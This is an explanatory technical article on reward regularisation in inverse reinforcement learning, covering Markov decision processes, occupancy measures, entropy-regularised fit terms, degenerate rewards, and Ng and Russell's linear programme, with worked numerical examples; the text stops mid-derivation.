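# Reward regularisation in inverse reinforcement learning: fitting demonstrations while keeping the learned reward simple

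## Background: learning a reward from demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring a reward function from observed behaviour. A reward function assigns a number to each situation and action, and researchers usually assume that the demonstrator was trying, with varying success, to collect as much reward as possible over time. Russell (1998) posed the problem in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*. Engineers have since used IRL to predict taxi drivers' routes and to teach a remote-controlled helicopter advanced manoeuvres from an expert's flights.

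Many reward functions can explain the same behaviour, so an IRL method needs a rule for choosing between them. One such rule, reward regularisation, subtracts from each reward's score a penalty that grows with the reward's complexity, so the method can choose a simpler reward over one that fits the behaviour slightly better. The exact statement of this rule uses terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns to act by maximising a reward.

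### Markov decision processes

The standard model of an agent that makes a sequence of decisions is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution over starting states, and transition probabilities p(s′ | s, a), the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. It also has a reward function r(s, a) and a discount factor γ ∈ [0, 1), which makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

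A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. The expected return of a policy is the discounted sum of the rewards that an agent following it can expect:

J(r, π) = E_π [ r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + … ]

The value function V^π(s) is the same sum for an agent that starts in state s. The action-value function Q^π(s, a) is the sum for an agent that starts in s, takes action a once, and follows π from then on, so that

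Q^π(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ p(s′ | s, a) V^π(s′).

A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher return.

Suppose an MDP has two states, left and right, and two actions, stay and move, which always work. The agent starts on the left, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The reward is −1 for moving from left to right, 2 for each step spent staying on the right, and 0 for everything else. If the agent moves right at once and stays there, the value of the right-hand state is 2 / (1 − 0.9) = 20, and the value of the left-hand state is −1 + 0.9 × 20 = 17. Waiting one step on the left before moving has an action value of 0.9 × 17 = 15.3, which is 1.7 less than moving at once.

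### Return as an inner product

The same return comes out of a different calculation, and most of the mathematics of reward penalties rests on it. The occupancy measure of a policy is the discounted frequency with which an agent following it visits each state-action pair:

ρ_π(s, a) = Σ_t γ^t P(s_t = s, a_t = a | π)

The return is the sum of each entry times the reward for that pair, J(r, π) = Σ ρ_π(s, a) r(s, a). This is the inner product of ρ_π and r, each treated as a list of numbers. The two-state example illustrates this sum for three policies.

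| State and action | Reward | ρ: move right at once, then stay | ρ: toss a coin on the left each step, stay once right | ρ: never leave the left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| left, stay | 0 | 0 | 0.91 | 10 |
| left, move | −1 | 1 | 0.91 | 0 |
| right, stay | 2 | 9 | 8.18 | 0 |
| right, move | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Return | | 17 | 15.45 | 0 |

Each column of frequencies sums to 1 / (1 − γ) = 10. The first policy's return is 1 × (−1) + 9 × 2 = 17, which matches the value function.

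*Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) uses an older result that a policy can produce a list of frequencies exactly when the list satisfies certain linear constraints. No entry can be negative, and the discounted visits to each state must equal its starting probability plus γ times the flow into it. For the right-hand state under the first policy, the second condition is 9 = 0 + 0.9 × (1 + 9). The occupancy measure also determines the policy, since dividing an entry by the total for its state gives the action probability (0.91 / 1.82 is the coin toss). Searching over policies is therefore equivalent to searching over points in a convex set, and for any fixed policy the return is linear in the reward.

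### The inverse problem

A reinforcement learning algorithm turns a reward function into behaviour. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) describes inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) as the inverse of that mapping. Fischer's *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2012) reproduces Russell's original statement of the problem, in which an observer has records of an agent's behaviour over time and in varied circumstances, records of its sensory inputs, and a model of the physical world that includes the agent's body. The observer must determine which reward function the agent is optimising.

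Andrew Ng and Russell formulated this as an MDP problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). The observer knows every part of the MDP except the reward r, sees optimal behaviour, and has to infer r from it. Two of their three algorithms assume that the observer knows the entire policy. The third uses a finite set of observed trajectories (sequences of states and actions), which they regarded as more realistic. The uses they had in mind were teaching a machine a skill from an expert and finding out what reward a natural system, such as an animal, is optimising.

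Later definitions are less strict. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) defines the problem as finding the reward that best explains the expert's policy or demonstrations, which leaves open how to score an explanation. "Expert" is the conventional term for the demonstrator, whose policy is π_E. In practice, the learner has some trajectories sampled from π_E and either the transition probabilities or a simulator that generates transitions.

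The assumption that the expert acts to maximise the reward directly can fail even when the expert is perfectly rational. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* gives the example of someone who wants coffee at eight every morning and would find it much easier to tell the machine so than to make the coffee for several days while it observes.

### Why learn a reward and not copy the actions

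Behavioural cloning, the obvious alternative to learning a reward, copies the expert directly. It treats each demonstrated state as an input and the expert's action as the correct output, and fits a policy by supervised learning. It needs no reward or simulator, but small errors compound. If a cloned policy picks a wrong action in 1% of the states the expert visits, its chance of making no mistakes over 100 steps is 0.99^100, or about 37%. A mistake can put the agent in a state that appears in no demonstration, where its error rate may be far higher. The course notes *Inverse RL* attribute this problem to supervised learning's assumption that states come from the expert's distribution, when at test time they come from the learner's own. One remedy is to keep asking the expert what to do in the states the learner reaches, but this requires an expert who is still available.

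Ho and Ermon argue that IRL avoids this problem because a learned reward ranks whole trajectories instead of fitting single time steps. Much of the benefit comes from the second stage, when the learner trains on the reward in the environment or a simulator and experiences the consequences of its own mistakes. This training takes a lot of computation, because many IRL algorithms solve a full reinforcement learning problem every time they adjust the reward. Ho and Ermon ask why someone who only wants to imitate should learn a reward at all.

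One answer is reuse. A policy is a list of what to do under one set of transition probabilities, and Arora and Doshi, following Russell, point out that even a slight change in those probabilities can make it useless while the reward still applies. Suppose that ice makes the move from left to right fail 95 times in 100, at a cost of 1 per attempt. A copied policy keeps trying, for a return of about −0.7. An agent that replans with the original reward stays where it is and gets 0. (The advantage depends on having learned the right reward, since rewards that agree in one environment can disagree in another.)

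A reward can also be much simpler to write down than the policy it explains. In chess, the reward is 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, while a good policy has to cover an astronomical number of positions. Ng and Russell wrote that "the reward function often provides a much more parsimonious description of behavior", as quoted in Rawat and Rust's (2026) survey, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Rewards for real tasks are rarely as simple as the one for chess. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of, a model of route preferences fitted to 110 million Google Maps trips, has a reward with 360 million parameters. The model improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%.

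### Entropy and the soft-optimal policy

The assumption that the expert acts optimally fits real demonstrators poorly. An MDP normally has a single best action in each state, so under this assumption every other action has probability zero, and one mistake by the expert rules out an otherwise correct reward. The usual fix is to assume that the expert values some randomness.

Entropy measures that randomness. In one state it is H(π(· | s)) = −Σ_a π(a | s) log π(a | s), which is 0 when the policy always picks the same action and log 2, about 0.69, when it picks between two equally likely actions. The discounted causal entropy H(π) sums these entropies over time, with the same weights γ^t as the return. It counts only the randomness in the agent's choices. Gleave and Toyer (2022) explain in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the entropy of whole trajectories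 would also include chance in the environment, so maximising it would favour actions with uncertain and possibly risky outcomes.

The soft-optimal policy for a reward r is the policy that maximises

J(r, π) + β H(π),

where β > 0 is the entropy weight. It has an explicit form, in which better actions are exponentially more likely:

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) / β) / Σ_a′ exp(Q(s, a′) / β)

Here Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′) as before, but V(s) is now β log Σ_a exp(Q(s, a) / β), a smoothed version of the maximum over actions. As β falls towards 0, the policy approaches an optimal one, and as β grows, it approaches choosing actions uniformly at random. In the two-state example with β = 1, the soft-optimal agent leaves the left state with probability 0.82 at each step and stays in the right state with probability 0.99. The second probability is higher because leaving the right state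 loses more reward than staying in the left. With β = 5, the two probabilities fall to 0.53 and 0.67.

Every action now has positive probability, so any set of demonstrations is possible under the model. Gleave and Toyer interpret the expert's lapses as random mistakes. Economists derived the same formula differently. Rawat and Rust explain that in economists' models, the person always takes the best action but responds to influences the observer cannot see, and the entropy term equals the expected contribution of those influences. Both interpretations give the same choice probabilities, so an observer cannot tell from those probabilities alone whether the expert is making mistakes or has unseen reasons.

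The entropy term also makes the optimal occupancy measure unique, because entropy is a strictly concave function of the occupancy measure, as Ho and Ermon prove. In ordinary reinforcement learning, which has no entropy term, several policies can be optimal.

### Overfitting and regularisation

Regularisation is a general remedy for models that fit their data too closely. In curve fitting, for example, suppose the true relation is y = x, and noisy measurements at x = 1, 2, 3 and 4 give 0.8, 2.3, 2.7 and 4.2. A cubic curve has four free coefficients and can pass through all four points exactly, but it predicts 9.0 at x = 5, where the truth is 5, because it has fitted the noise. A regularised fit instead minimises the squared error plus λ times the square of the cubic coefficient. At λ = 18 the curve misses the four measurements by between 0.1 and 0.3 and predicts 5.5 at x = 5. As λ grows without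 limit, the curve approaches the best straight line, which predicts 5.15. Too much regularisation can also remove the true relation. If the penalty covered the slope as well, a large enough λ would flatten the line to a constant 2.5.

IRL runs the same risk when the class of rewards is rich. If a reward can take any value at each state-action pair, it can be high on the few pairs that occur in the demonstrations and low everywhere else, which amounts to memorising the data. Ho and Ermon allow every such function and note that IRL can then easily overfit a finite dataset, so they subtract a convex penalty ψ from the objective. A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never runs below the graph.

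The entropy term is often called a regulariser too, but it acts on the policy. It spreads out the behaviour that follows from a given reward but does not limit how complicated that reward can be. An IRL objective can contain both an entropy term and a reward regulariser, with β and λ set separately.

### Costs, rewards and symbols

Some papers, including Ho and Ermon's, minimise a cost c = −r instead of maximising a reward r. Ho and Ermon's learner minimises expected cost minus entropy, which is the same as maximising J(r, π) + H(π), the soft-optimal objective with β = 1. When a cost is rewritten as a reward, a sum-of-squares penalty stays the same, but a penalty that treats positive and negative values differently needs the sign of its argument flipped. Notation also varies between papers. For example, Rawat and Rust write β for the discount factor and σ for the entropy weight.

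| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| r(s, a) | reward for action a in state s; the cost is −r(s, a) |
| π_E, π | the expert's policy; any candidate policy to compare with it |
| γ | discount factor |
| J(r, π) | expected discounted return of π under r |
| ρ_π(s, a) | occupancy measure of π |
| H(π), β | discounted causal entropy of π; its weight |
| ψ(r), λ | penalty on the complexity of the reward; its strength |

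## The reward learning problem as a maximisation

IRL becomes an optimisation problem once every candidate reward has a score. The usual score compares the expert's return under a reward with the best return any policy could get under it.

### The fit term

For a reward r, the fit term is

G(r) = J(r, π_E) − max_π J(r, π).

The expert's own policy is one of the candidates, so the maximum is at least J(r, π_E), and G(r) is never positive. It equals 0 exactly when the expert is optimal under r. Otherwise, its absolute value is how far the expert's return falls below the maximum. In the two-state example, moving right immediately earns 17 and no policy earns more, so the reward perfectly fits an expert who does this. An expert who tosses a coin to choose an action in the left state earns 15.45, so G(r) = −1.55.

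Maximising G over all rewards fails as a learning method because the zero reward already reaches the maximum. If r = 0 everywhere, every policy has a return of 0, so G(0) = 0. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* points out that all policies are optimal under this reward, so it is a solution to every IRL problem. *Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Jeon, Su et al., 2020) notes that any constant reward has the same defect. Researchers call such rewards degenerate, and *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* treats degeneracy as a key issue for all three of its algorithms.

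Subtracting a penalty does not help until the fit term changes. Multiplying a reward by a positive number c multiplies its fit by c, so any positive multiple of a perfect fit is also a perfect fit. The perfect fits therefore include rewards of every size, down to zero. A penalty that grows with the size of the reward is smallest at zero, so for any λ > 0 the zero reward becomes the only solution.

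### Comparing the expert with other policies

One repair takes the expert out of the comparison. The margin of a reward is the gap between the expert's return and the best return among the other policies:

M(r) = J(r, π_E) − max_{π ≠ π_E} J(r, π)

The zero reward has a margin of 0, while a reward under which the expert earns more than every alternative has a positive margin. The set of alternatives has to leave out policies that are almost identical to the expert's, since their returns would be almost identical too and the margin would shrink to 0. A common choice is the finite set of deterministic policies, which always take the same action in a given state. In the two-state example, the best deterministic alternative to moving right and staying there is never leaving the left state, which earns 0, so the margin is 17.

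Doubling every reward raises this margin to 34, and multiplying by a thousand raises it to 17,000, so the margin has no maximum unless something limits the size of the reward. Course slides from Brown University (2024) list this as a problem with Ng and Russell's linear programme and cap the reward of each state. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write the reward as a weighted sum of known features of a state, such as whether a car has just collided with another, and limit the length of the weight vector to 1. A third option is to require a margin of 1 and look for the smallest reward that achieves it. *Learning from Failures* (2025) notes that the number 1 is arbitrary, because the margin scales with the reward's parameters.

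Maximum margin planning is a method for learning route preferences. As *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) describes it, the method adds a margin term to the reward of every candidate route, including the demonstrated one. The score is the demonstrated route's original reward minus the highest adjusted reward of any route between the same endpoints. Suppose the margin is zero along the demonstrated route and positive elsewhere. A reward function that is zero everywhere then scores below 0, because a route that departs from the demonstration has a positive adjusted reward. A reward function scores 0 only if the demonstrated route beats each alternative by at least that alternative's margin.

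Margins suit an expert who always takes the same action in a given state. If the expert randomises, its return is an average of the returns of deterministic policies. At least one of those policies must do at least as well as the expert, so the expert's margin is never positive.

### Adding entropy to the comparison

The other repair keeps all policies in the comparison and gives each candidate a bonus for randomness:

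G_β(r) = J(r, π_E) − max_π [ J(r, π) + βH(π) ]

The policy that attains the maximum is the soft-optimal policy for r, written π_r below. The expert's policy is still a candidate, so the maximum is at least J(r, π_E) + βH(π_E). Subtracting this from J(r, π_E) gives

G_β(r) ≤ −βH(π_E).

The bound does not depend on r. Since each reward has only one soft-optimal policy, a reward reaches the bound exactly when the expert is soft-optimal for it. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out how far any other reward falls short. For tasks with a fixed number of steps, their result amounts to

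G_β(r) = −βH(π_E) − β D_KL(π_E, π_r).

D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the trajectory distributions of the two policies. It is the average, over the expert's trajectories, of the log ratio of a trajectory's probability under π_E to its probability under π_r. It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise, so maximising G_β means finding the reward whose soft-optimal policy behaves most like the expert.

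The zero reward is no longer a universal solution. Its soft-optimal policy picks actions uniformly at random, so it fits perfectly only if the expert also acts uniformly at random. In the two-state example with β = 1, the expert who moves right at once and stays there has no entropy, so the upper bound is 0. The original reward scores −0.29 and the zero reward scores −6.93.

The entropy term also fixes the scale of the reward relative to β. Doubling r alone makes the soft-optimal policy less random, so if r fits the demonstrations, 2r is too large. Doubling both r and β leaves the policy unchanged, so demonstrations can only determine the ratio r/β. Many papers set β = 1. Even then, different rewards can have the same soft-optimal policy. For example, adding the same constant to every reward does not change the policy.

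### Maximum causal entropy IRL

The entropy version, maximum causal entropy IRL, was introduced by Brian Ziebart and originally derived as a problem about policies. The derivation, which Gleave and Toyer explain, assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features, r_θ(s, a) = θ · φ(s, a), with unknown weights θ. Let μ_π be the vector of expected discounted feature totals under a policy π, and μ_E the same vector for the expert. The policy's expected return is θ · μ_π, so a learner whose policy has μ_π = μ_E matches the expert's expected return whatever the true weights are.

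Many policies can satisfy this condition. The method selects the one with the highest causal entropy, on the principle that the choice should assume as little as possible beyond the feature totals. The standard technique for a maximisation with constraints is to attach a price to each violation and form the Lagrangian

Λ(π, θ) = H(π) + θ · (μ_π − μ_E).

The learner maximises Λ over policies and then minimises the result over the prices θ. Since θ · μ_π is the return of π under r_θ, the maximum over policies is

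max_π [ J(r_θ, π) + H(π) ] − J(r_θ, π_E),

which is −G_β(r_θ) with β = 1. Minimising it over θ is the same as maximising the fit, and the prices on feature mismatches are the weights of the learned reward. Ho and Ermon apply the argument with one constraint for every state-action pair. The learner's occupancy measure must then equal the expert's at every entry, and the price of each entry is the cost of that state-action pair.

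### Ten demonstrations of one choice

A one-step task is enough to show what each version learns. The agent chooses A, B or C. In ten demonstrations the expert chooses A eight times, B twice and C never, so the expert's estimated return is 0.8 r_A + 0.2 r_B, where r_A and r_B are the rewards for choosing A and B.

The hard version, without entropy, has the fit term

G(r) = 0.8 r_A + 0.2 r_B − max(r_A, r_B, r_C).

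The score reaches 0 only if r_A = r_B and r_C is no higher. If r_A = 1 and the other two rewards are 0, the expert gives up a reward of 1 in two choices out of ten, and the score is −0.2. The hard version therefore has to treat A and B as equally good, even though the expert chose A four times as often. A learner could instead assume that the expert intended A and maximise A's margin over the other two actions, with all rewards between −1 and 1. This would give r_A = 1 and r_B = r_C = −1, so B, which the expert chose twice, would get the same reward as C, which the expert never chose.

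With an entropy term and β = 1, the maximum over policies has an explicit form, and the fit term is

G_β(r) = 0.8 r_A + 0.2 r_B − log(e^{r_A} + e^{r_B} + e^{r_C}).

The derivative of the average log-likelihood with respect to an action's reward is the action's share of the demonstrations minus its probability under the soft-optimal policy. These two quantities can be equal for both A and B. The soft-optimal policy then chooses A four times as often as B, as in the demonstrations, so r_A − r_B = ln 4, or about 1.39. The learned reward therefore preserves how often A was chosen relative to B, which the hard version loses.

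The derivative with respect to r_C is never zero at a finite reward, because C never appears in the demonstrations but always has a positive probability. Lowering r_C therefore always improves the fit, and the maximisation pushes it towards minus infinity. In the table, r_A = 1.39 and r_B = 0 throughout. The last column gives the fit for an expert who actually chooses C 5% of the time and otherwise chooses A and B in the ratio 4 to 1.

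| r_C | Probability of C | Fit to the ten demonstrations | Fit to the true expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.167 | −0.683 | −0.738 |
| −2 | 0.026 | −0.527 | −0.683 |
| −5 | 0.001 | −0.502 | −0.807 |
| −10 | 0.00001 | −0.500 | −1.056 |

Ten demonstrations from such an expert would contain no C with probability 0.95^10, or about 60%. As r_C falls, the fit to the demonstrations keeps improving towards its limit of −0.500, but the fit to the true expert improves at first and then gets worse, as with the cubic curve in the regression example.

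Ho and Ermon show that, in general, if rewards can take any value and the penalty is constant, which amounts to no penalty, the learned policy matches the expert's occupancy measure exactly. With a finite set of demonstrations from a large environment, most entries of the estimated occupancy measure are zero. The learned policy must then avoid those state-action pairs simply because the data are limited.

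### The penalised problem

The reward penalty addresses this overfitting. The full problem is to find the reward r that maximises

J(r, π_E) − max_π [ J(r, π) + βH(π) ] − λψ(r).

In the example, a penalty on large rewards would stop r_C at a finite value, below which the penalty would increase by more than the fit improved. *RIZE* (2025) writes the same objective with β = 1 and λ absorbed into ψ.

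At the other extreme, a large enough λ can still make the zero reward optimal, because most penalties are smallest there and the penalty can outweigh any improvement in fit. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization* (2025) analyses how to set λ for an absolute-value penalty so that the learned reward has as few non-zero entries as possible without being zero everywhere.

The expert's return is linear in r. For each candidate policy, the quantity in brackets is a linear function of r plus a constant, and the maximum of such functions is convex. Subtracting this maximum from the expert's return therefore gives a concave function, so every local maximum is global. A convex penalty preserves this property, and a strictly convex one, such as a sum of squares, leaves only one solution. Ho and Ermon require the penalty to be convex in the full list of reward values, not in the parameters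 of the model that produces them. If a neural network produces the reward, the objective can still have poor local maxima in the network's parameters.

### Solving a task to score a reward

For a fixed reward, finding the maximum over π is itself a reinforcement learning problem. A learner cannot even score a reward without working out what an agent would do under it. The basic algorithm is a loop:

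1. Solve the reinforcement learning problem for the current reward, which gives π_r.
2. Work out how often π_r visits each state-action pair, from the transition probabilities or from simulated runs.
3. Raise the reward of pairs that the expert visits more often than π_r and lower the reward of pairs that the expert visits less often, in proportion to the difference. Then adjust for the slope of the penalty.
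4. Repeat until the reward stops changing.

The third step follows the gradient of the objective, which is ρ_E − ρ_{π_r} − λ∇ψ(r), where ρ_E is the expert's occupancy measure. The gradient has no term for how π_r changes with r because π_r already maximises the value, so a small change in it has no first-order effect on that value. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove the corresponding result for general state and action spaces, namely that the derivative of the best attainable value with respect to the reward is the occupancy measure of the soft-optimal policy.

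The method for the first step depends on the task. Gleave and Toyer use soft value iteration, which computes values backwards from the last time step, with the smoothed maximum in place of the ordinary one. Maximum margin planning on a road network uses Dijkstra's algorithm to find the best route. Abbeel and Ng use a general reinforcement learning algorithm. Each round of their method finds the weights that give the expert the largest margin over the policies found so far, then computes an optimal policy for those weights and adds it to the set. The method stops when the margin falls below a chosen tolerance.

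To save computation, a learner can instead improve the policy a little, improve the reward a little, and repeat. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023), an earlier paper by Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, updates both simultaneously in one loop. *Convergence of a model-free entropy-regularized inverse reinforcement learning algorithm* (2024) describes such methods as a game between a policy player and a reward player. It adds that the methods have succeeded in applications, but researchers know little about when they converge.

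### The order of the maximum and the minimum

The game has a single payoff,

L(r, π) = J(r, π_E) − J(r, π) − βH(π) − λψ(r),

which the reward player maximises and the policy player minimises. The reward learning problem is max over r of min over π: the reward comes first and the policy responds to it. The reverse order, min over π of max over r, starts with a policy and then looks for the reward that exposes its largest shortfall against the expert. Moving second is an advantage, so the value of the reverse problem is never lower, and it can be strictly higher.

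Consider an expert who chooses A and B equally often, with rewards between −1 and 1, no entropy term and no penalty. Suppose the learner can use only deterministic policies. If the reward player moves first, its best choice is r_A = r_B, and the value is 0. If the learner moves first and picks A, the reward player can respond with r_A = −1 and r_B = 1. The expert then averages 0 and the learner gets −1, so the value is 1. By symmetry, picking B also gives 1. If the learner can instead choose each action with probability 1/2, it matches the expert, and the value is 0 in both orders.

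The two orders give the same value when the payoff is concave in the reward and convex in the occupancy measure, and all randomised policies are allowed. Entropy and a convex penalty satisfy these conditions. Ho and Ermon use this to show that the learned reward and its soft-optimal policy form a saddle point, a pair in which neither player can do better by changing alone. IRL finds the reward in that pair, and reinforcement learning then finds the policy. Using neural networks for the reward and policy generally breaks the conditions, so the guarantee no longer applies.

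Even when the values agree, solving the problem in the reverse order may not single out one reward. If λ = 0 and the learner's policy matches the expert's, the difference J(r, π_E) − J(r, π) is 0 for every r, so all rewards are equally good responses to the policy. A strictly convex penalty removes this ambiguity because it leaves one best reward for each policy, just as the entropy term leaves one best policy for each reward.

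### Equivalence with maximum likelihood

Maximum likelihood, the standard statistical method for fitting a model to data, means choosing the parameters that make the data most probable. *Maximum Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Vroman, 2014) applies it to IRL with a model in which the probability of an action grows exponentially with its value. For the soft-optimal policy, this approach is closely related to the entropy version of the fit term.

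In the three-action example they coincide. With β = 1, the log-probability of action a is r_a − log(e^{r_A} + e^{r_B} + e^{r_C}). The average of this over the ten demonstrations is exactly G_β(r), so the third column of the table above is also the average log-likelihood of a demonstration.

Tasks with several steps add a complication. Assume a fixed number of steps and no discounting, as Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour do. The formula for the soft-optimal policy gives

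β log π_r(a | s) = r(s, a) + E[V(s′)] − V(s),

where V is the soft value function and E[V(s′)] is its average over the possible next states. Adding this up along a trajectory cancels most of the values. What remains is

total reward − J*(r) = β × (log-probability of the actions) + δ,

where J*(r) = max_π [J(r, π) + βH(π)]. The left-hand side is the trajectory's contribution to the fit term. The correction δ adds up, over all transitions, the value of the state that the agent reached minus the average value of the states it could have reached. It measures how lucky the agent was, including luck in the starting state.

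Luck averages out to zero over the whole distribution of the expert's trajectories. In the population, therefore, the fit term is exactly β times the expected log-likelihood, and both methods have the same solutions. If the starting state and all transitions are deterministic, δ is zero for every trajectory and the equivalence also holds on any finite sample. With random transitions and a finite sample, some average luck is left over and the two objectives differ. Gleave and Toyer, who derive the equivalence by comparing gradients, consider it a reasonable approximation for large datasets. (With discounting, the log-probability of the action at step t has weight γ^t, so the result is no longer a true likelihood.)

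The correction also affects how hard the problem is to solve. Maximising the fit is always a convex problem, because the negative of the fit is a convex function of the reward. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that maximum likelihood is also a convex problem under deterministic transitions but may not be under random ones. Their counterexample has two states, x and y, two actions, a and b, and two steps. The agent starts in x. Action a always leads to y, while b leads to x or y with equal probability. The only rewards come at the second step, where a earns θ_x in state x and θ_y in state y. The data consist of one trajectory, in which the agent chose b, reached y and then chose a.

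The table gives both losses for two rewards and the reward halfway between them, with β = 1. The last column is the negative log-likelihood minus the correction.

| (θ_x, θ_y) | Negative log-likelihood | Correction δ | Negative fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 4) | 1.292 | 0.946 | 0.346 |
| (−4, 2) | 1.480 | 1.054 | 0.426 |
| Midpoint: (−1, 3) | 1.643 | 1.368 | 0.275 |

The negative log-likelihood is higher at the midpoint than at either end, so it is not convex, and a downhill search can get stuck on the wrong side of the hump. The negative fit is lower at the midpoint than at either end. The two losses differ because the likelihood depends only on the agent's choices, including the gamble on b, while the fit term also includes the reward from reaching y by luck.

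The same paper shows that behavioural cloning is a special case of the fit problem. For any policy π that gives every action positive probability, the reward r(s, a) = β log π(a | s) makes π soft-optimal and gives every state a value of 0. The future then doesn't affect the choice of action, and the correction is zero even when transitions are random. Maximising the fit over rewards of this form is the same as choosing the policy with the highest likelihood, which is behavioural cloning.

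This result qualifies the argument that IRL avoids the errors of cloning. In a deterministic environment, IRL with unrestricted rewards and no penalty has the same solutions as cloning with unrestricted policies, so any advantage in learning from few demonstrations has to come from limits on the reward. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour conclude that, computation aside, IRL is preferable when a reward with few parameters explains the expert but the policy is hard to describe directly, and that cloning is preferable in the opposite case.

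### Regularising the policy and regularising the reward

Jeon and colleagues use the phrase "regularised IRL" for regularising the policy, not the reward. They replace the entropy term with a general convex function Ω of the action probabilities in each state, so that an agent maximises

J_Ω(r, π) = E_π [ Σ_t γ^t ( r(s_t, a_t) − Ω(π(· | s_t)) ) ].

Setting Ω = −βH gives back the soft-optimal objective. The regularised IRL problem is to choose r to maximise J_Ω(r, π_E) − max_π J_Ω(r, π). The expert's return now includes the Ω term, which adds a constant that does not depend on r, so the best value becomes 0 instead of −βH(π_E) and the solutions stay the same. If Ω is strongly convex (curved by at least a minimum amount everywhere), each reward has only one optimal policy, so a constant reward no longer makes every expert policy optimal.

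Jeon and colleagues also give an explicit solution. If Ω′(s, a) is the derivative of Ω with respect to the probability of action a in state s, evaluated at the expert's policy, then

r(s, a) = Ω′(s, a) − Σ_a′ π_E(a′ | s) Ω′(s, a′) + Ω(π_E(· | s))

makes the expert uniquely optimal. An agent that maximises this reward is in effect minimising a measure of distance between its own action probabilities and the expert's. For the ordinary entropy with β = 1, the formula reduces to r(s, a) = log π_E(a | s), the reward that links IRL to cloning.

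Other choices of Ω give different rewards for the same behaviour. Jeon and colleagues study, for example, Tsallis entropy, a family of measures of randomness that includes ordinary entropy as a limiting case. One member of the family corresponds to Ω(p) = Σ_a p(a)² − 1, for which the formula gives r_A = −0.08, r_B = −1.28 and r_C = −1.68 in the three-action example. The reward of C is now finite, 0.4 below that of B, even though C still has zero probability, because this regulariser allows an optimal policy to rule out an action altogether. Any lower value of r_C would fit equally well.

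Changing Ω therefore does not prevent the overfitting. It changes which reward corresponds to a given pattern of behaviour, but the best-fitting reward still reproduces the sample frequencies, including the zero for C. The reward penalty ψ(r) can prevent this, because the penalty for an exact match can outweigh the improvement in fit.

With an entropy term of weight β and a penalty of weight λ on the sum of squared rewards, the learned policy depends only on the product βλ. For example, β = 1 with λ = 0.2 produces the same policy as β = 2 with λ = 0.1, but the learned rewards are twice as large in the second case. Ho and Ermon describe a similar relationship when rewards are restricted to a given set. Enlarging the set has the same effect on the policy as weakening the entropy term.

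## Sparse rewards: the absolute-value penalty

A reward is sparse if it is zero in most states. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell favour sparse rewards by subtracting λ times the sum of the rewards' absolute values from the objective. Their first algorithm assumes that the expert's policy is known and deterministic. It also assumes that the reward depends only on the state, so with n states the reward is a list R of n numbers.

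### When a policy is optimal

Relabel the actions so that the expert's action is a₁ in every state. Let P_a1 be the matrix whose row i gives the probability of each next state when the agent takes a₁ in state i, and let P_a be the same matrix for another action a. The values of the states under the expert's policy satisfy V = R + γP_a1 V, so

V = (I − γP_a1)^(-1) R,

where I is the identity matrix. The inverse always exists because γ is less than 1.

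Suppose the agent takes action a once in state i and then follows the expert. This is worth R_i + γP_a(i)V, where P_a(i) is row i of P_a. Following the expert from the start is worth R_i + γP_a1(i)V. By Bellman's optimality condition, the expert's policy is optimal exactly when no such single deviation is an improvement in any state. The immediate reward R_i is the same on both sides, so the condition is that P_a1 V is at least P_a V in every entry. Substituting for V gives Ng and Russell's result:

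(P_a1 − P_a)(I − γP_a1)^(-1) R ≥ 0 for every other action a.

Fischer describes this as the condition for the expert's policy to be the only optimal one, but uniqueness requires strict inequalities. With "≥", the expert's action can tie with another. Every constant reward, including zero, satisfies the condition because all actions tie in every state.

The condition is linear in R, which makes it easy to combine with an objective. In the general problem, a large λ can favour a reward that fits the expert less well. Under this condition, every permitted reward makes the expert exactly optimal, so λ only affects the choice among those rewards.

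### The linear programme

Ng and Russell choose between these explanations with two heuristics. The first prefers rewards under which a deviation is costly. Define the gap in a state as the value of the expert's action minus the value of the next-best action. The second heuristic prefers small rewards. Together they give the problem

maximise Σ_i min_{a ≠ a₁} [ (P_a1(i) − P_a(i))(I − γP_a1)^(-1) R ] − λ Σ_i |R_i|

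subject to the optimality condition and |R_i| ≤ R_max for every state.

The true difference in action values is γ times the expression in square brackets. Omitting γ only rescales λ. The sum weights all states equally, including those the expert would never reach from the usual starting point.

The minima and absolute values in the objective are not linear, but a standard reformulation with two extra variables per state turns the problem into a linear programme. The first variable must be at most the gap for every alternative action, and the second must be at least both R_i and −R_i. Maximising the sum of the first variables minus λ times the sum of the second gives the same answer as the original problem. Standard software reliably finds a global optimum for linear programmes.

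### A three-state example

Take three states and γ = 0.5. The expert moves from state 1 to state 2, then to state 3, and stays there. The only alternative action returns the agent to state 1 from anywhere. The values under the expert's policy are

V₃ = 2R₃, V₂ = R₂ + R₃, V₁ = R₁ + 0.5R₂ + 0.5R₃.

The gap in state 1 is V₂ − V₁ = −R₁ + 0.5R₂ + 0.5R₃. In states 2 and 3 it is V₃ − V₁ = −R₁ − 0.5R₂ + 1.5R₃. The summed gap is therefore

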